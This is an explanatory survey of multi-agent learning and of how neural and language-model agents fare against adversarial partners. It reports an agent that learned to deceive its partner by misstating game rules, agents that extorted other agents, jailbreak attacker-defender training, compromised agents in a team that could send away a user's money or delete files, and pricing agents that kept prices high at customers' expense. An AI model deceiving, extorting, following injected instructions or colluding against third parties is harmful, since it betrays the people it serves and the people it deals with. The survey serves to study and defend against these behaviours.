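Proofs that an equilibrium exists often use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which requires each agent's best responses to form a convex set. In a convex Markov game, the best responses form a convex set of occupancy measures but not always a convex set of policies. Gemp and colleagues show that the set of best-response policies can still be shrunk continuously to a point, so a more general fixed-point theorem applies. Every convex Markov game therefore has an equilibrium in pure strategies. "Pure" here means that each agent uses a single policy, which may randomize its actions, rather than drawing a policy at random before the game.

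Gemp and colleagues search for an equilibrium using the gradient of each agent's utility, the direction of change in its occupancy measure that raises its utility fastest. Part of the gradient usually points towards frequencies that break the flow equations, so they remove that part by projection. If the remaining part has length g, the agent can gain at most √2 · g by switching to another policy, because a concave utility never rises faster than its current slope and no two occupancy measures are more than √2 apart.

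The method also gives each agent a bonus of τ times the entropy of its occupancy measure, which rewards varied behaviour. Without the bonus, g can be large even at an equilibrium if an agent never uses some action, because the gradient may point towards a negative frequency. Allowing for the bonus, the bound on what agent i can gain in the original game is

exploitability of agent i ≤ τ · log(|S||Aᵢ|) + √2 · g

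where |S| is the number of states and |Aᵢ| the number of the agent's actions. With four states, two actions and τ = 0.01, the first term is about 0.02. The algorithm adjusts all the policies to reduce the sum of the squared lengths, which Gemp and colleagues call the projected-gradient loss, and gradually lowers τ.

The bound holds for any policies the algorithm produces, but the algorithm may never reach an equilibrium. It also requires the transition probabilities and control over every agent's policy during training.

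### A safety limit in a warehouse

In one test, two robots collect packages at a shared pickup point and take them to separate drop-off points. Each robot can move fast or slowly, and fast drop-offs earn more. If only one robot moves fast when both are at the pickup point, it leaves sooner at the other's expense, but it is dangerous for both to move fast. Gemp and colleagues therefore penalized any robot that moved fast at the pickup point in more than 10% of all steps.

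When both robots were at the pickup point, they moved fast 69% of the time without the penalty and 42% of the time with it. The 42% is within the 10% limit because the limit applies to the share of all steps, and both robots are at the pickup point in about a fifth of all steps, based on the transition probabilities in the paper's code. The penalty therefore cut fast moves at the shared pickup point from about 15% of all steps to about 9%.

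These numbers are only a rough guide, because the printed code contains an error. If one robot moves fast and the other slowly, the probabilities of the three outcomes in which at least one robot leaves add up to 1.2, so the probability that both stay is −0.2.

The penalty also counts each robot's fast moves separately, although the danger comes from both moving fast at once. Because the robots choose independently, both moved fast in about 48% of shared pickups without the penalty and about 18% with it.

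### A fairness term with a poor result

Gemp and colleagues tested fairness in a version of the concert game. When the players go to the same concert, the one who prefers it gets 3 and the other gets 2. When they go to different concerts, both get nothing. Each player also loses the squared difference between how often the two go to Bach together and how often they go to Stravinsky together.

In all ten trials, each player learned to choose its own favourite 60% of the time, whatever had happened in the previous round. The players go to Bach together with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and to Stravinsky with the same probability, so the fairness penalty is almost zero. But they go separately 52% of the time, and each earns only 0.24 × 3 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.2 a round.

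Each player's security value is 1.2, so the learned policies gain nothing from cooperation. Even the less favoured player would earn 2 if both players always went to the same concert. If they alternated between the concerts together, each would earn 2.5, as the egalitarian bargaining solution recommends, and the penalty would still be close to zero.

The fairness term measures only the difference between the two frequencies, so players who never meet satisfy it, because the difference is zero. Never meeting is also an equilibrium, so a fairness term needs to be combined with a way of choosing among equilibria or a requirement that payoffs be high as well as equal.

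### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The entropy bonus can help agents reach a better equilibrium. In a Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player 0.67 for mutual cooperation and 0.33 for mutual defection, a large bonus at the start of training made the agents try every outcome, including mutual cooperation. As the bonus shrank, they converged to policies that cooperate 73% of the time after mutual cooperation and defect 81% of the time after mutual defection. Each agent received 0.47, while two rival algorithms converged to permanent defection.

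In another experiment, Gemp and colleagues replaced the bonus with a penalty for departing from recorded human play. The learned policy stayed close to the human one and earned 0.48, compared with 0.46 for the human policy. A player could gain almost nothing by deviating from it. The paper gives the human policy's exploitability as 0.47, which seems about ten times too high. Under the published probabilities, the best response to the human policy is to cooperate in every round, which earns about 0.51, only 0.05 more than the human policy earns.

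### Algorithms with convergence guarantees

*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) gives the first algorithms that provably approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum convex Markov games. In one, the first player nearly completes its best response before the second player takes a single small step. In the other, the players take turns making small steps of different sizes. Both add a term to the objective so that one player has a unique best response, which changes smoothly with the other player's policy.

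The guaranteed convergence is slow, since halving the permitted error multiplies the proven upper bound on the number of updates by about 45 for the first algorithm and 64 for the second. Kalogiannis and colleagues tested both algorithms on rock-paper-scissors with a useless fourth action. Because of the added term, exploitability fell to a small positive value instead of zero. A larger term made learning faster but left more exploitability. Neither player has to reveal its policy to the other, but the guarantee assumes that both use the algorithm.

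*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) allows an agent's utility to depend on the other agents' occupancy measures as well as its own. A designer can then set a target for how often a team of patrol robots as a whole visits each place. The utility must be concave in all the occupancy measures together, which rules out some natural objectives, such as a penalty on the product of two robots' frequencies of moving fast.

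Barakat and colleagues also simplify the proof that equilibria exist. If every state has some chance of occurring whatever policies the agents use, an agent that can't improve its policy by a small change can't improve it by a large one either. An equilibrium is then any set of policies that a gradient step leaves unchanged, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem shows that one exists.

The learning algorithm doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. Its convergence guarantee covers only potential games, in which a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its policy. Halving the permitted error requires about 16 times as much data with a simulator that can start from any state, and about 32 times as much without one. Agents whose utilities depend on each other's behaviour must broadcast their estimated occupancy measures, and the algorithm assumes these reports are accurate.

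### Limits on cost and workload

Many safety requirements don't need a convex Markov game. Constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning can express them as limits on each agent's total discounted cost. For the warehouse limit, with γ = 0.99, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to each fast move a robot makes at the shared pickup point and limit the robot's discounted total to 10.

*Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm for teams whose members share one reward but have separate cost limits. These limits are hard to enforce separately because one agent's action can increase another's costs. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light and disrupts traffic, which endangers other cars later. The algorithm raises the weight on an agent's cost when the agent exceeds its limit and lowers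 it otherwise. In tests on simulated robots whose body parts are separate agents, the algorithm outperformed an earlier, more complicated method.

Ekpo, Liur and colleagues (2025), in *AdaFair-MARL*, use a similar adaptive weight to share work fairly. They measure fairness by Jain's index. If agent i completes wᵢ tasks and there are n agents, the index is

(Σwᵢ)² / (n · Σwᵢ²)

Jain's fairness index equals 1 when all agents do the same amount of work and 1/n when one of n agents does all of it. If three agents split nine tasks 4–3–2, the index is 0.93. A 6–2–1 split lowers it to 0.66. The workloads that meet a given threshold form a convex set. The algorithm increases the penalty for unfairness while the index is below the threshold and reduces the penalty once the index reaches it.

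Ekpo and colleagues tested this in a simulated hospital where three agents resuscitate a patient. The table shows averages over five runs:

| Method | Task success | Workload index | Episodes meeting the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness penalty | 83% | 0.33 | – |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 87% | 0.43 | – |
| Fixed penalty of 30 | 90% | 0.47 | – |
| Adaptive, threshold 0.55 | 93% | 0.60 | 100% |
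| Adaptive, threshold 0.65 | 90% | 0.64 | 100% |
| Adaptive, threshold 0.75 | 90% | 0.67 | 99% |
| Adaptive, threshold 0.85 | 86% | 0.93 | 99% |

The adaptive penalty produced fairer workloads than the fixed ones and did not reduce task success below the level without a penalty. But the last two columns contradict each other. The average index could not be as low as 0.67 if 99% of episodes had an index of at least 0.75, or as low as 0.64 if every episode reached 0.65. The near-perfect compliance rates are therefore unreliable. With the strictest threshold, the penalty also rose to its maximum and stayed there, so by the algorithm's measure, the constraint was never securely met.

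### Fairness in the group's objective

Another option is to change what the group maximizes. Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, have all the agents maximize the sum of a function of each agent's expected total reward x:

U(x) = x^(1 − α) / (1 − α), or log x when α = 1

At α = 0, the objective is the total reward, and as α grows, it gives more weight to the agent with the least reward. Suppose two agents can earn either 3 and 1 or 1.8 each. The objective is higher for the unequal outcome at α = 0.5 and for the equal one at α = 1. During training, if one agent's expected reward is four times another's, its weight is half the other's at α = 0.5 and a quarter at α = 1.

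The agents update their policies one at a time in random order, and each accounts for the updates made before its own. Xu and colleagues prove that the shared objective never falls if each update is small enough, and that the policies approach Nash equilibria. The proof assumes that rewards are positive and that agents see the full state. The practical algorithms only approximate the method covered by the proof.

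Xu and colleagues tested two versions in Cleanup and in Harvest, where apples stop growing back if the agents pick too many. In Harvest, both versions collected slightly more apples than algorithms that maximize total reward, and shared them more equally. In Cleanup, they gained little efficiency, and an older fairness method without these guarantees seemed to do better. One version became unstable at α = 1.5. With a high α, training depends heavily on the worst-off agent, so the whole group suffers if that agent learns badly.

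### Envy and guilt

Agents can also keep separate objectives and each dislike inequality. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a model of human behaviour from economics:

utility = own reward − envy × (average amount by which others are ahead) − guilt × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

Each average covers all the other agents and counts zero for those to whom it doesn't apply. Since agents receive rewards at different times, the comparison uses running totals in which older rewards count for less. These terms give an agent an early signal of harm. Picking too many apples brings immediate reward and does its damage later, but the resulting inequality changes the agents' utilities almost at once.

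In groups of five, guilt improved cooperation in Cleanup if enough agents had it, while envy did not. In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt, even if only one of the five agents had it. The envious agent fined those who picked too many apples, which made overpicking less profitable. The best results came with an envy weight of 5. With that weight in a group of five, each point the agent takes from someone ahead of it raises its utility by 1.25.

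Equal rewards are a poor target if agents have different abilities or opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) finds that inequity aversion handles these differences poorly and sometimes gives agents a reason to defect. The paper instead compares each agent's reward with its potential and gives different types of agent different weights. This increased cooperation and required only local information, but the designer had to set the weights in advance.

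### When one agent ignores the requirement

Nearly all of these methods assume that the agents share an objective or train together. Suppose that one player in the concert game has no fairness term and always goes to its favourite. If the second player joins it in a share q of the rounds, the second player earns 2q and loses q² to the fairness penalty. Its total, 2q − q², is highest at q = 1, so it always joins. The first player then earns 3, more than the 2.5 it would get by alternating.

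With twice the weight on fairness, the other player now joins in only half the rounds, and the stubborn player earns 1.5. The fairness term then deters stubbornness, as LAFF's punishments do, but it also reduces the fair player's payoff from 2 to 1.

The learned policy for the Prisoner's Dilemma protects its user less well. According to the published probabilities, it still cooperates in about 20% of rounds against a permanent defector. The defector earns 0.47, the same as it would earn by using the learned policy. The agent earns 0.27, although always defecting would have guaranteed it 0.33. The policy has low exploitability because the defector doesn't gain by defecting, but it isn't conservative, because the agent's losses continue for as long as the game lasts.

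Gemp and colleagues also studied a game in which three players can each put their savings into a pool, which grows by 30% before the players share it equally. If each has savings of 1 and all contribute, each gains 0.3. If one contributes nothing, that player gains 0.87 and the other two each lose 0.13. The learned policy rarely contributes unless others do, so a permanent free-rider gains little from it. But the free-rider also ends cooperation for everyone, and the published probabilities imply that in more than 90% of rounds nobody contributes.

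A workload constraint can be too loose or too strict. If one of three hospital agents does nothing and the other two share the work equally, Jain's index is 0.67. A threshold of 0.65 therefore allows one agent to be completely idle. A threshold of 0.75 doesn't, but if one agent stays idle, the other two incur the penalty however they divide the work.

The equilibrium guarantee of Xu and colleagues has a similar gap. It ensures that no agent can improve the group's shared score by changing its policy alone, but an agent that values only its own apples may still gain by leaving others to clean the river. The others have no built-in reason to punish it, because their objective counts its apples too. Envious agents do punish free-riders, but this deters them only if they learn from the fines.

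Liu and colleagues instead design an algorithm that controls only one player, so it does not need joint training. It also chooses occupancy measures, but the flow equations depend on the opponent's strategy, and the algorithm learns these equations only after choosing. It therefore has to minimize regret under constraints that keep changing. It aims for a high payoff rather than a fair one.

An agent can meet some requirements without the other agent's cooperation, and Blackwell's approachability test identifies which ones. For example, a warehouse robot can keep its share of fast moves below 10% whatever the other robot does, but it can't make the other robot slow down.

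## How neural and language-model agents fare against adversarial partners

Most agents built from neural networks have no equivalent of Blackwell's test to show that they are safe. They learn from rewards, and their designers judge their safety by testing them against opponents. Like any other learner, they should secure a minimum payoff, gain from cooperating with willing partners and avoid rewarding exploiters. But an agent can seem to do all of this until it plays an opponent who has studied it.

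### Anticipating the other player's learning

A naive learner treats the other player as a fixed part of its environment and changes its strategy in whatever direction currently raises its payoff. Two naive learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma usually end up defecting. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, one of the two methods that Stastny and colleagues later tested. A LOLA agent maximizes the payoff it expects after its opponent's next learning step.

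Let V₁ and V₂ be the two agents' expected payoffs, and let ∇₁ and ∇₂ mean the rate of change as agent 1 or agent 2 adjusts its strategy. Agent 1 then changes its strategy by

δ · [∇₁V₁ + η · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ · ∇₁∇₂V₂]

Here δ is agent 1's step size and η is the step size it assumes for agent 2. A naive learner would use only the first term. The second term multiplies what agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's strategy by agent 1's influence on that change.

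*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021) applies the idea to a simple bargaining game. A proposer offers to split $10 either fairly, with $5 each, or unfairly, keeping $8. The responder accepts every fair offer but can reject an unfair one, which leaves both with nothing. Suppose the proposer is fair half the time and the responder accepts half of the unfair offers. Accepting more of them raises the responder's payoff at a rate of 1, so a naive responder accepts more. But doing so also reduces the proposer's incentive to be fair at a rate of 8, and the responder gains an average of $4 when an offer is fair rather than unfair. With η = 0.1, the LOLA responder's total gradient is 1 − 0.1 × 4 × 8 = −2.2, so it starts rejecting more unfair offers.

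In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat. A LOLA agent also earned more than a naive learner when the two played each other.

### Reciprocity with an equal, extortion of a naive learner

The foresight that produces tit-for-tat can also produce extortion. An extortioner makes the same kind of unfair offer that Manipulator can make as a leader. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, it might cooperate half the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. A naive learner then moves towards full cooperation and earns 0.375, while the extortioner earns 0.875 and takes five-sixths of the gains.

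When two such extortioners meet, each cooperates half as often as the other just did, and cooperation dies out. Either could then raise its payoff from 0.25 to 0.375 by always cooperating, because the other would respond by cooperating half the time.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained learning-aware agents that remember several games in a row, so they can see how their opponents change between games. These agents became extortioners when trained against naive learners, but when two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents also learned to cooperate. Groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because none of their members could observe a naive learner responding to incentives.

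The result also explains when LOLA cooperates. A LOLA agent that looks only a few learning steps ahead simulates an opponent much like its real one, which is itself hard to extort. An agent that looks 20 steps ahead simulates an opponent that has had time to give in. Two agents that look this far ahead try to extort each other, and both earn little.

Unlike LOLA, Meulemans and colleagues' method doesn't require the opponent's parameters or learning rule. It must, however, assign credit correctly when the opponent learns from many games at once. If a naive learner averages over 100 parallel games, one action changes its next update about a hundredth as much as it would with a single game, but that change affects all 100 games that follow. An earlier method gave too much weight to the current game, and agents trained with it fell back into defection.

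In a two-player version of Cleanup, the learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the competing methods, because the river was cleaner and the players spent less time attacking each other.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show that agents can learn to cooperate without a mechanism designed for it. They trained sequence models, the type of network behind language models, to play 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a randomly generated fixed strategy, and had to work out from the moves which kind of opponent it faced. The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other, but they learned to defect if the researchers told them who the opponent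 was or removed the fixed strategies.

An agent trained against varied opponents learns to find a best response during the game, which makes it a follower. Weis and colleagues froze one such agent and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two extortioners were then trained together, they moved towards cooperation, as in the earlier work. The main experiments don't test the finished cooperative agents against a new opponent trained to exploit them, so they show how cooperation can arise but not how well it would survive an attack.

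### Choosing how much foresight to give an agent

If foresight helps agents, the people who deploy them might compete to give theirs more of it. Hutter studied this choice by letting each principal (the person an agent acts for) set η, the learning step size the agent expects from its opponent. The agents' own step size stayed at 1. The agents could also predict how their opponent would act towards them, which makes something like tit-for-tat possible even in a single round.

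In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation yielded a payoff of 30 and mutual defection 10. Two LOLA agents with η = 3 averaged 29.8 after 1,000 learning steps. Neither principal could gain noticeably by choosing another η, so there was no arms race toward greater foresight.

Chicken turned out differently. Two agents that yielded got 30 each, a lone darer got 40 while the other got 0, and two that dared got −30 each. The table shows the average payoff to the agent in each row:

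| | Opponent's η = 1 | η = 3 | η = 10 | η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **η = 1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **η = 3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **η = 10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **η = 30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

Setting η to 3 scores best, or within a point of the best, against every opponent. But if both principals choose it, they average about 21, barely more than the 20 that two naive learners would get. Agents that used a common approximation of LOLA with a high η did far worse. Each expected the other to yield, so both dared and got −30, when yielding would have guaranteed at least 0.

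### Advantage alignment

LOLA is too expensive for large models, since its cost grows with the square of the number of parameters. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, achieve a similar effect with a small change to ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average behaviour in the same situation. Normal training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Duque and colleagues replace the agent's advantage A₁ at step t with

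A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)] · A₂(t)

The sum covers all earlier steps k, A₂ is the other player's advantage, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the extra term.

Suppose βγ is 1, and defecting now would be worth 0.2 to the agent and −0.6 to its partner. If the agent has done well so far and the sum is 0.5, the adjusted advantage is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so training discourages defection. If the agent has done badly and the sum is −0.5, the adjusted advantage is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so training encourages defection. The agent so learns to reward good treatment and punish bad treatment.

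Agents trained this way played roughly tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a game of collecting coins, they cooperated with each other, and a permanent defector could not exploit them. Duque and colleagues also prove that the extra term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, but this offers limited reassurance because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

### Language models in social dilemmas

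Language models often start out cooperative. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares several models with people, who cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round in both conditions. When partners changed, a Gemma model's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and a Phi model's rose from 28% to 50%. High cooperation rates are weak evidence of safety, because a model that cooperates whatever its partner does is easy to exploit.

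Further training can remove this cooperative tendency. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with standard reinforcement learning, each model playing against itself. The models became greedy in all three games tested.

In one of the games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then both state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. Since each player wins half the time, honest players who give every coin to the winner average 50 per round. A player who always asks for all ten gets at least five, which guarantees an average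 of 27.5. This is the security value, because no request does better against a partner who asks for everything.

Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters using advantage alignment, and compared it with versions trained to maximize either their own reward (greedy) or the sum of both players' rewards (cooperative). These are the average payoffs per round:

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
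|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Aligned | Aligned | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Aligned | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Aligned | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The aligned agent comes close to meeting all the standards. Against a greedy partner, it averages 1.3 less than its security value, a small loss that would add up over a long game. With a copy of itself, it captures 63% of the possible gains. A greedy partner also does worse against it than an aligned partner does, getting 30.0 rather than 41.6. If principals could choose only among these three agents, aligned play would be a learning equilibrium, but so would greedy play, because the best reply to a greedy agent is another greedy agent.

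Training was less reliable than the averages suggest. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. If those two earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46. With the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and the model's output became malformed. Training also requires access to the other player's rewards, although the finished agent doesn't need them.

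More capable models can design cooperative strategies as well as play them. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 improved the instructions and tools that other models used to write programs for playing Cleanup with ten agents. When the aim was to help the worst-off agent, it introduced a schedule of turns for cleaning the river. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, the worst-off agent's total rose from below −80 to 290, while the group's efficiency fell by only about 1%. But one program controlled all ten agents, so none of them could skip its turn. The experiment shows that these models can find a fair arrangement, but it doesn't test whether agents with different owners would keep to it.

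### Opponents trained against one fixed agent

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to beat one particular agent. Because that agent no longer changes, the attacker faces an ordinary learning problem and can train for as long as needed. It doesn't have to play well in general, only to find a weakness in this one agent, so it can defeat an agent that is otherwise stronger.

Piche and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, run with low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to exploit the larger one in Trust-and-Split, and the gap kept widening. One of its methods was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beats rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, also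 at low effort, gave a similar result.

Piche and colleagues then repeated the attack on frozen copies of the aligned agent. In eight runs, the attacker found nothing to exploit and learned to cooperate, which earned it a higher payoff. This is the best evidence so far that a trained language-model agent can make exploitation unprofitable, but it is weaker than a proof, because a different attacker might find a weakness that this one missed. They acknowledge that they have no worst-case guarantee. All the models they attacked date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models that reason for longer may be harder to fool about the rules of rock-paper-scissors.

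### Exploiting a model that keeps learning

Letting an agent go on learning doesn't necessarily protect it. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, paired two copies of a small Gemma model. One was a naive learner that updated after every 20-round game. The other, the shaper, updated only after five games and kept a running count of the outcomes, so it could learn how its play affected the naive learner's later behaviour. These were the average payoffs per round after training:

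| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper at first cooperated often enough to keep the naive learner cooperating, then slowly cooperated less until it was defecting almost all the time. The naive learner kept cooperating and earned 0.10 a round, although defecting would have guaranteed it 1.

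No opponent could hold Hedge so far below its security value in the long run. Proximal policy optimization, the standard training method used here, has no such guarantee against an opponent that adapts to it. The shaper did about as well against learners that initially cooperated 25%, 50% or 75% of the time.

Shaping can also help both players. In Stag Hunt, pairs of naive learners usually settled on the poorer equilibrium and averaged 1.30 each, but when one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. When Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation earned the highest reward, the shaper led the naive learner to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma too. The model has only 2 billion parameters and could choose only between two one-word actions, so larger models that can talk to each other may behave differently.

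Language-model agents show other weaknesses in longer social interactions. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) places them in a simulated New York City, where adversarial agents repeatedly try to mislead them. Successive rounds of training made the agents somewhat more successful and more selective about whom to trust, but they remained vulnerable to sustained manipulation. They tended to fail by trusting others too readily or drifting from their goals as conflicting advice accumulated, and rarely by obeying a single bad instruction. The safest version of the agents did not perform best.

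### Training an attacker and a defender together

One response to adversarial policies is to train against them from the start. In the talk *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) described a game in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful answer, and the defender replies. A second model scores the replies. The defender loses if it says something harmful or refuses a harmless request, so it can't win by refusing everything.

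When only the attacker learns, it tends to find a few successful prompts and repeat them. If the defender also learns, it soon blocks each new attack, so the attacker has to look for others. Jaques reported that training both led to up to 95% fewer harmful outputs than standard safety training, and a 5% increase in refusals.

The game is zero-sum, so an equilibrium strategy guarantees the defender its security value. If the defender can answer every prompt acceptably, that value is the best possible score, and at equilibrium no prompt can lead to an unacceptable answer.

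However, the guarantee holds only at equilibrium, and nothing ensures that training reaches it. Near an equilibrium, a few prompts may still work. If the best one works 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it 500 times has more than a 99% chance of getting a harmful answer. A 95% reduction on test prompts doesn't rule this out, because the attacker can pick from the remaining 5%.

No one can measure how far a trained defender is from equilibrium, because Li and Huang's exact check of the worst case is practical only in small games. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 fragments. "Acceptable" also means acceptable to the scoring model, so even a defender at a perfect equilibrium would reproduce that model's mistakes.

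### Designing systems that withstand a compromised member

An adversary may also be one of the agent's own teammates. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) studies teams of language-model agents that work together on tasks such as planning trips or writing code. An attacker can take over a set number of the agents and rewrite their instructions, but can't change the team's tools or who can communicate with whom.

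MaMa treats team design as a game in which a leader proposes the agents, their tools and their lines of communication, and a follower responds with the most damaging attack it can find. The leader tries to maximize the sum of two scores, one for the quality of the team's work when nobody interferes and one for its safety under attack. In the experiments, GPT-5.1 designed the teams, Qwen3 32B attacked them and Llama 3.3 70B played the team members. For each design, the attacker tried 25 attacks, and the designer used the five strongest to improve the next version.

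The table gives safety scores from 1 to 5 when the attacker controls one agent, averaged over the five strongest attacks. The initial teams already had common safeguards, such as limits on which tools each agent could use:

| Task | Initial team, no attack | Initial team, attacked | MaMa's team, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
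| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

A single compromised agent in the initial teams could send large sums of money to a bank account or delete all the user's files. MaMa's designs often require one agent to request any action, another to prepare it and a third to approve it. The quality of the work stayed about the same or improved.

The designs also worked fairly well against attacks they had not been built for. An attacker trying to cause a specific harmful action succeeded 17% of the time in travel planning and 25% in code generation, compared with 56% and 47% against the initial safeguards. When the attacker hid malicious instructions in a tool's output, MaMa's team did best in travel planning and personal assistance, but in code generation, simply telling agents to treat marked text only as data worked slightly better.

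Most of the teams stayed safe with up to three compromised agents, but beyond that safety often fell steeply. Designing a team to withstand more attackers from the start can lower its quality. When Nöther and colleagues designed the personal assistant to withstand three attackers instead of one, its quality score fell from 3.4 to 1.5.

MaMa's formulation assumes that the follower finds the most damaging attack, but in practice the follower is a language model with 25 attempts. Nöther and colleagues found that more attempts rarely produced stronger attacks, though this may reflect the limits of that model. Replacing the attacker with a Gemma model produced broadly similar scores. Neither test puts an upper limit on what a more capable attacker could do. A targeted attack that succeeds 17% of the time is already a serious risk for a team that can spend its user's money.

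## From protecting the agent's payoff to protecting people

A guaranteed minimum payoff protects people only if the payoff reflects what matters to them. The payoff may leave out things the agent's principal cares about, and it usually leaves out the interests of everyone else.

### What the payoff leaves out

Suppose a company's purchasing agent receives a payoff equal to the discount it gets on each order. A supplier offers £10 off but shortens the warranty, which costs the company £15. The agent's payoff is £10, but the company is £5 worse off.

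The methods for limiting exploitation don't help here, because they all work from the agent's payoff. A risk budget like ARCTIC's would grow after the order, so the agent would take more risks with this supplier. LAFF would have no reason to punish, because its payoff would be above its fairness threshold. Unlike in the attack on the Cournot firms, nobody has falsified the payoff. The agent measures the discount correctly, but protecting people requires measuring something other than the discount.

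A guarantee does carry over to the principal if the designer can limit how much the payoff overstates the principal's benefit. If the overstatement is never more than d in a round, an agent whose payoff averages at least v gives its principal an average benefit of at least v − d. In the example, d is 15, so a guarantee of breaking even becomes a guarantee of losing no more than £15 an order. More experience doesn't reduce d, because the agent never observes the value of the warranty. A supplier that adapts to the agent may also learn to cut costs on things the agent doesn't observe.

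Researchers often call an AI system aligned if it acts according to the values and preferences of its principal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that capable agents can each be aligned with their own principals and still produce disastrous outcomes when they interact.

### Two shops and their customers

Take two shops that sell the same product, which costs them £4 a unit. Each day, their pricing agents choose between a low price of £6 and a high price of £8. There are 100 customers, of whom 80 would pay up to £10 and 20 would pay up to £7. They buy from the cheaper shop, or divide equally between the shops if the prices are the same. These are the shops' daily profits in pounds:

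| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| **High price** | 160, 160 | 0, 200 |
| **Low price** | 200, 0 | 100, 100 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each shop can guarantee itself £100, its security value, by charging the low price. If both agents learn to charge the high price, each shop earns £60 more.

Each customer who buys gains the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid. At the low price, these gains total £340 a day. At the high price, 20 customers buy nothing and the other 80 gain £2 each, for a total of £160. The shops therefore earn £120 more a day by cooperating, while their customers lose £180.

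Yet the outcome meets every standard the shops' designers might have set. Neither shop exploits the other, and equal profits of £160 are the egalitarian bargaining solution. A single round of punishment also passes LAFF's test for enforcement, since undercutting the other shop gains £40 one day and loses £60 the next. An agent designed to deter exploitation would therefore punish a rival for cutting its price, even though customers want lower prices.

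Either shop could protect the customers on its own by always charging the low price, which guarantees the shop £100 and its customers £340 whatever the other shop does. A designer could therefore write both guarantees into Blackwell's target set. But the shop's owner would give up the chance of an extra £60 a day. An agent would prefer low prices at both shops to high prices at both only if it valued each pound of the customers' gain at more than a third of a pound of its own profit.

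Few owners are likely to choose such an agent. *Cooperative Agents*, part of a curriculum from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in this field, makes the general point that most people and companies would prefer an assistant that protects their own interests to one that always puts the common good first. Regulators or whoever runs the market may therefore have to protect third parties.

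Algorithms may already have raised prices in this way. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017. Adoption increased profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors.

### When cooperation is the failure

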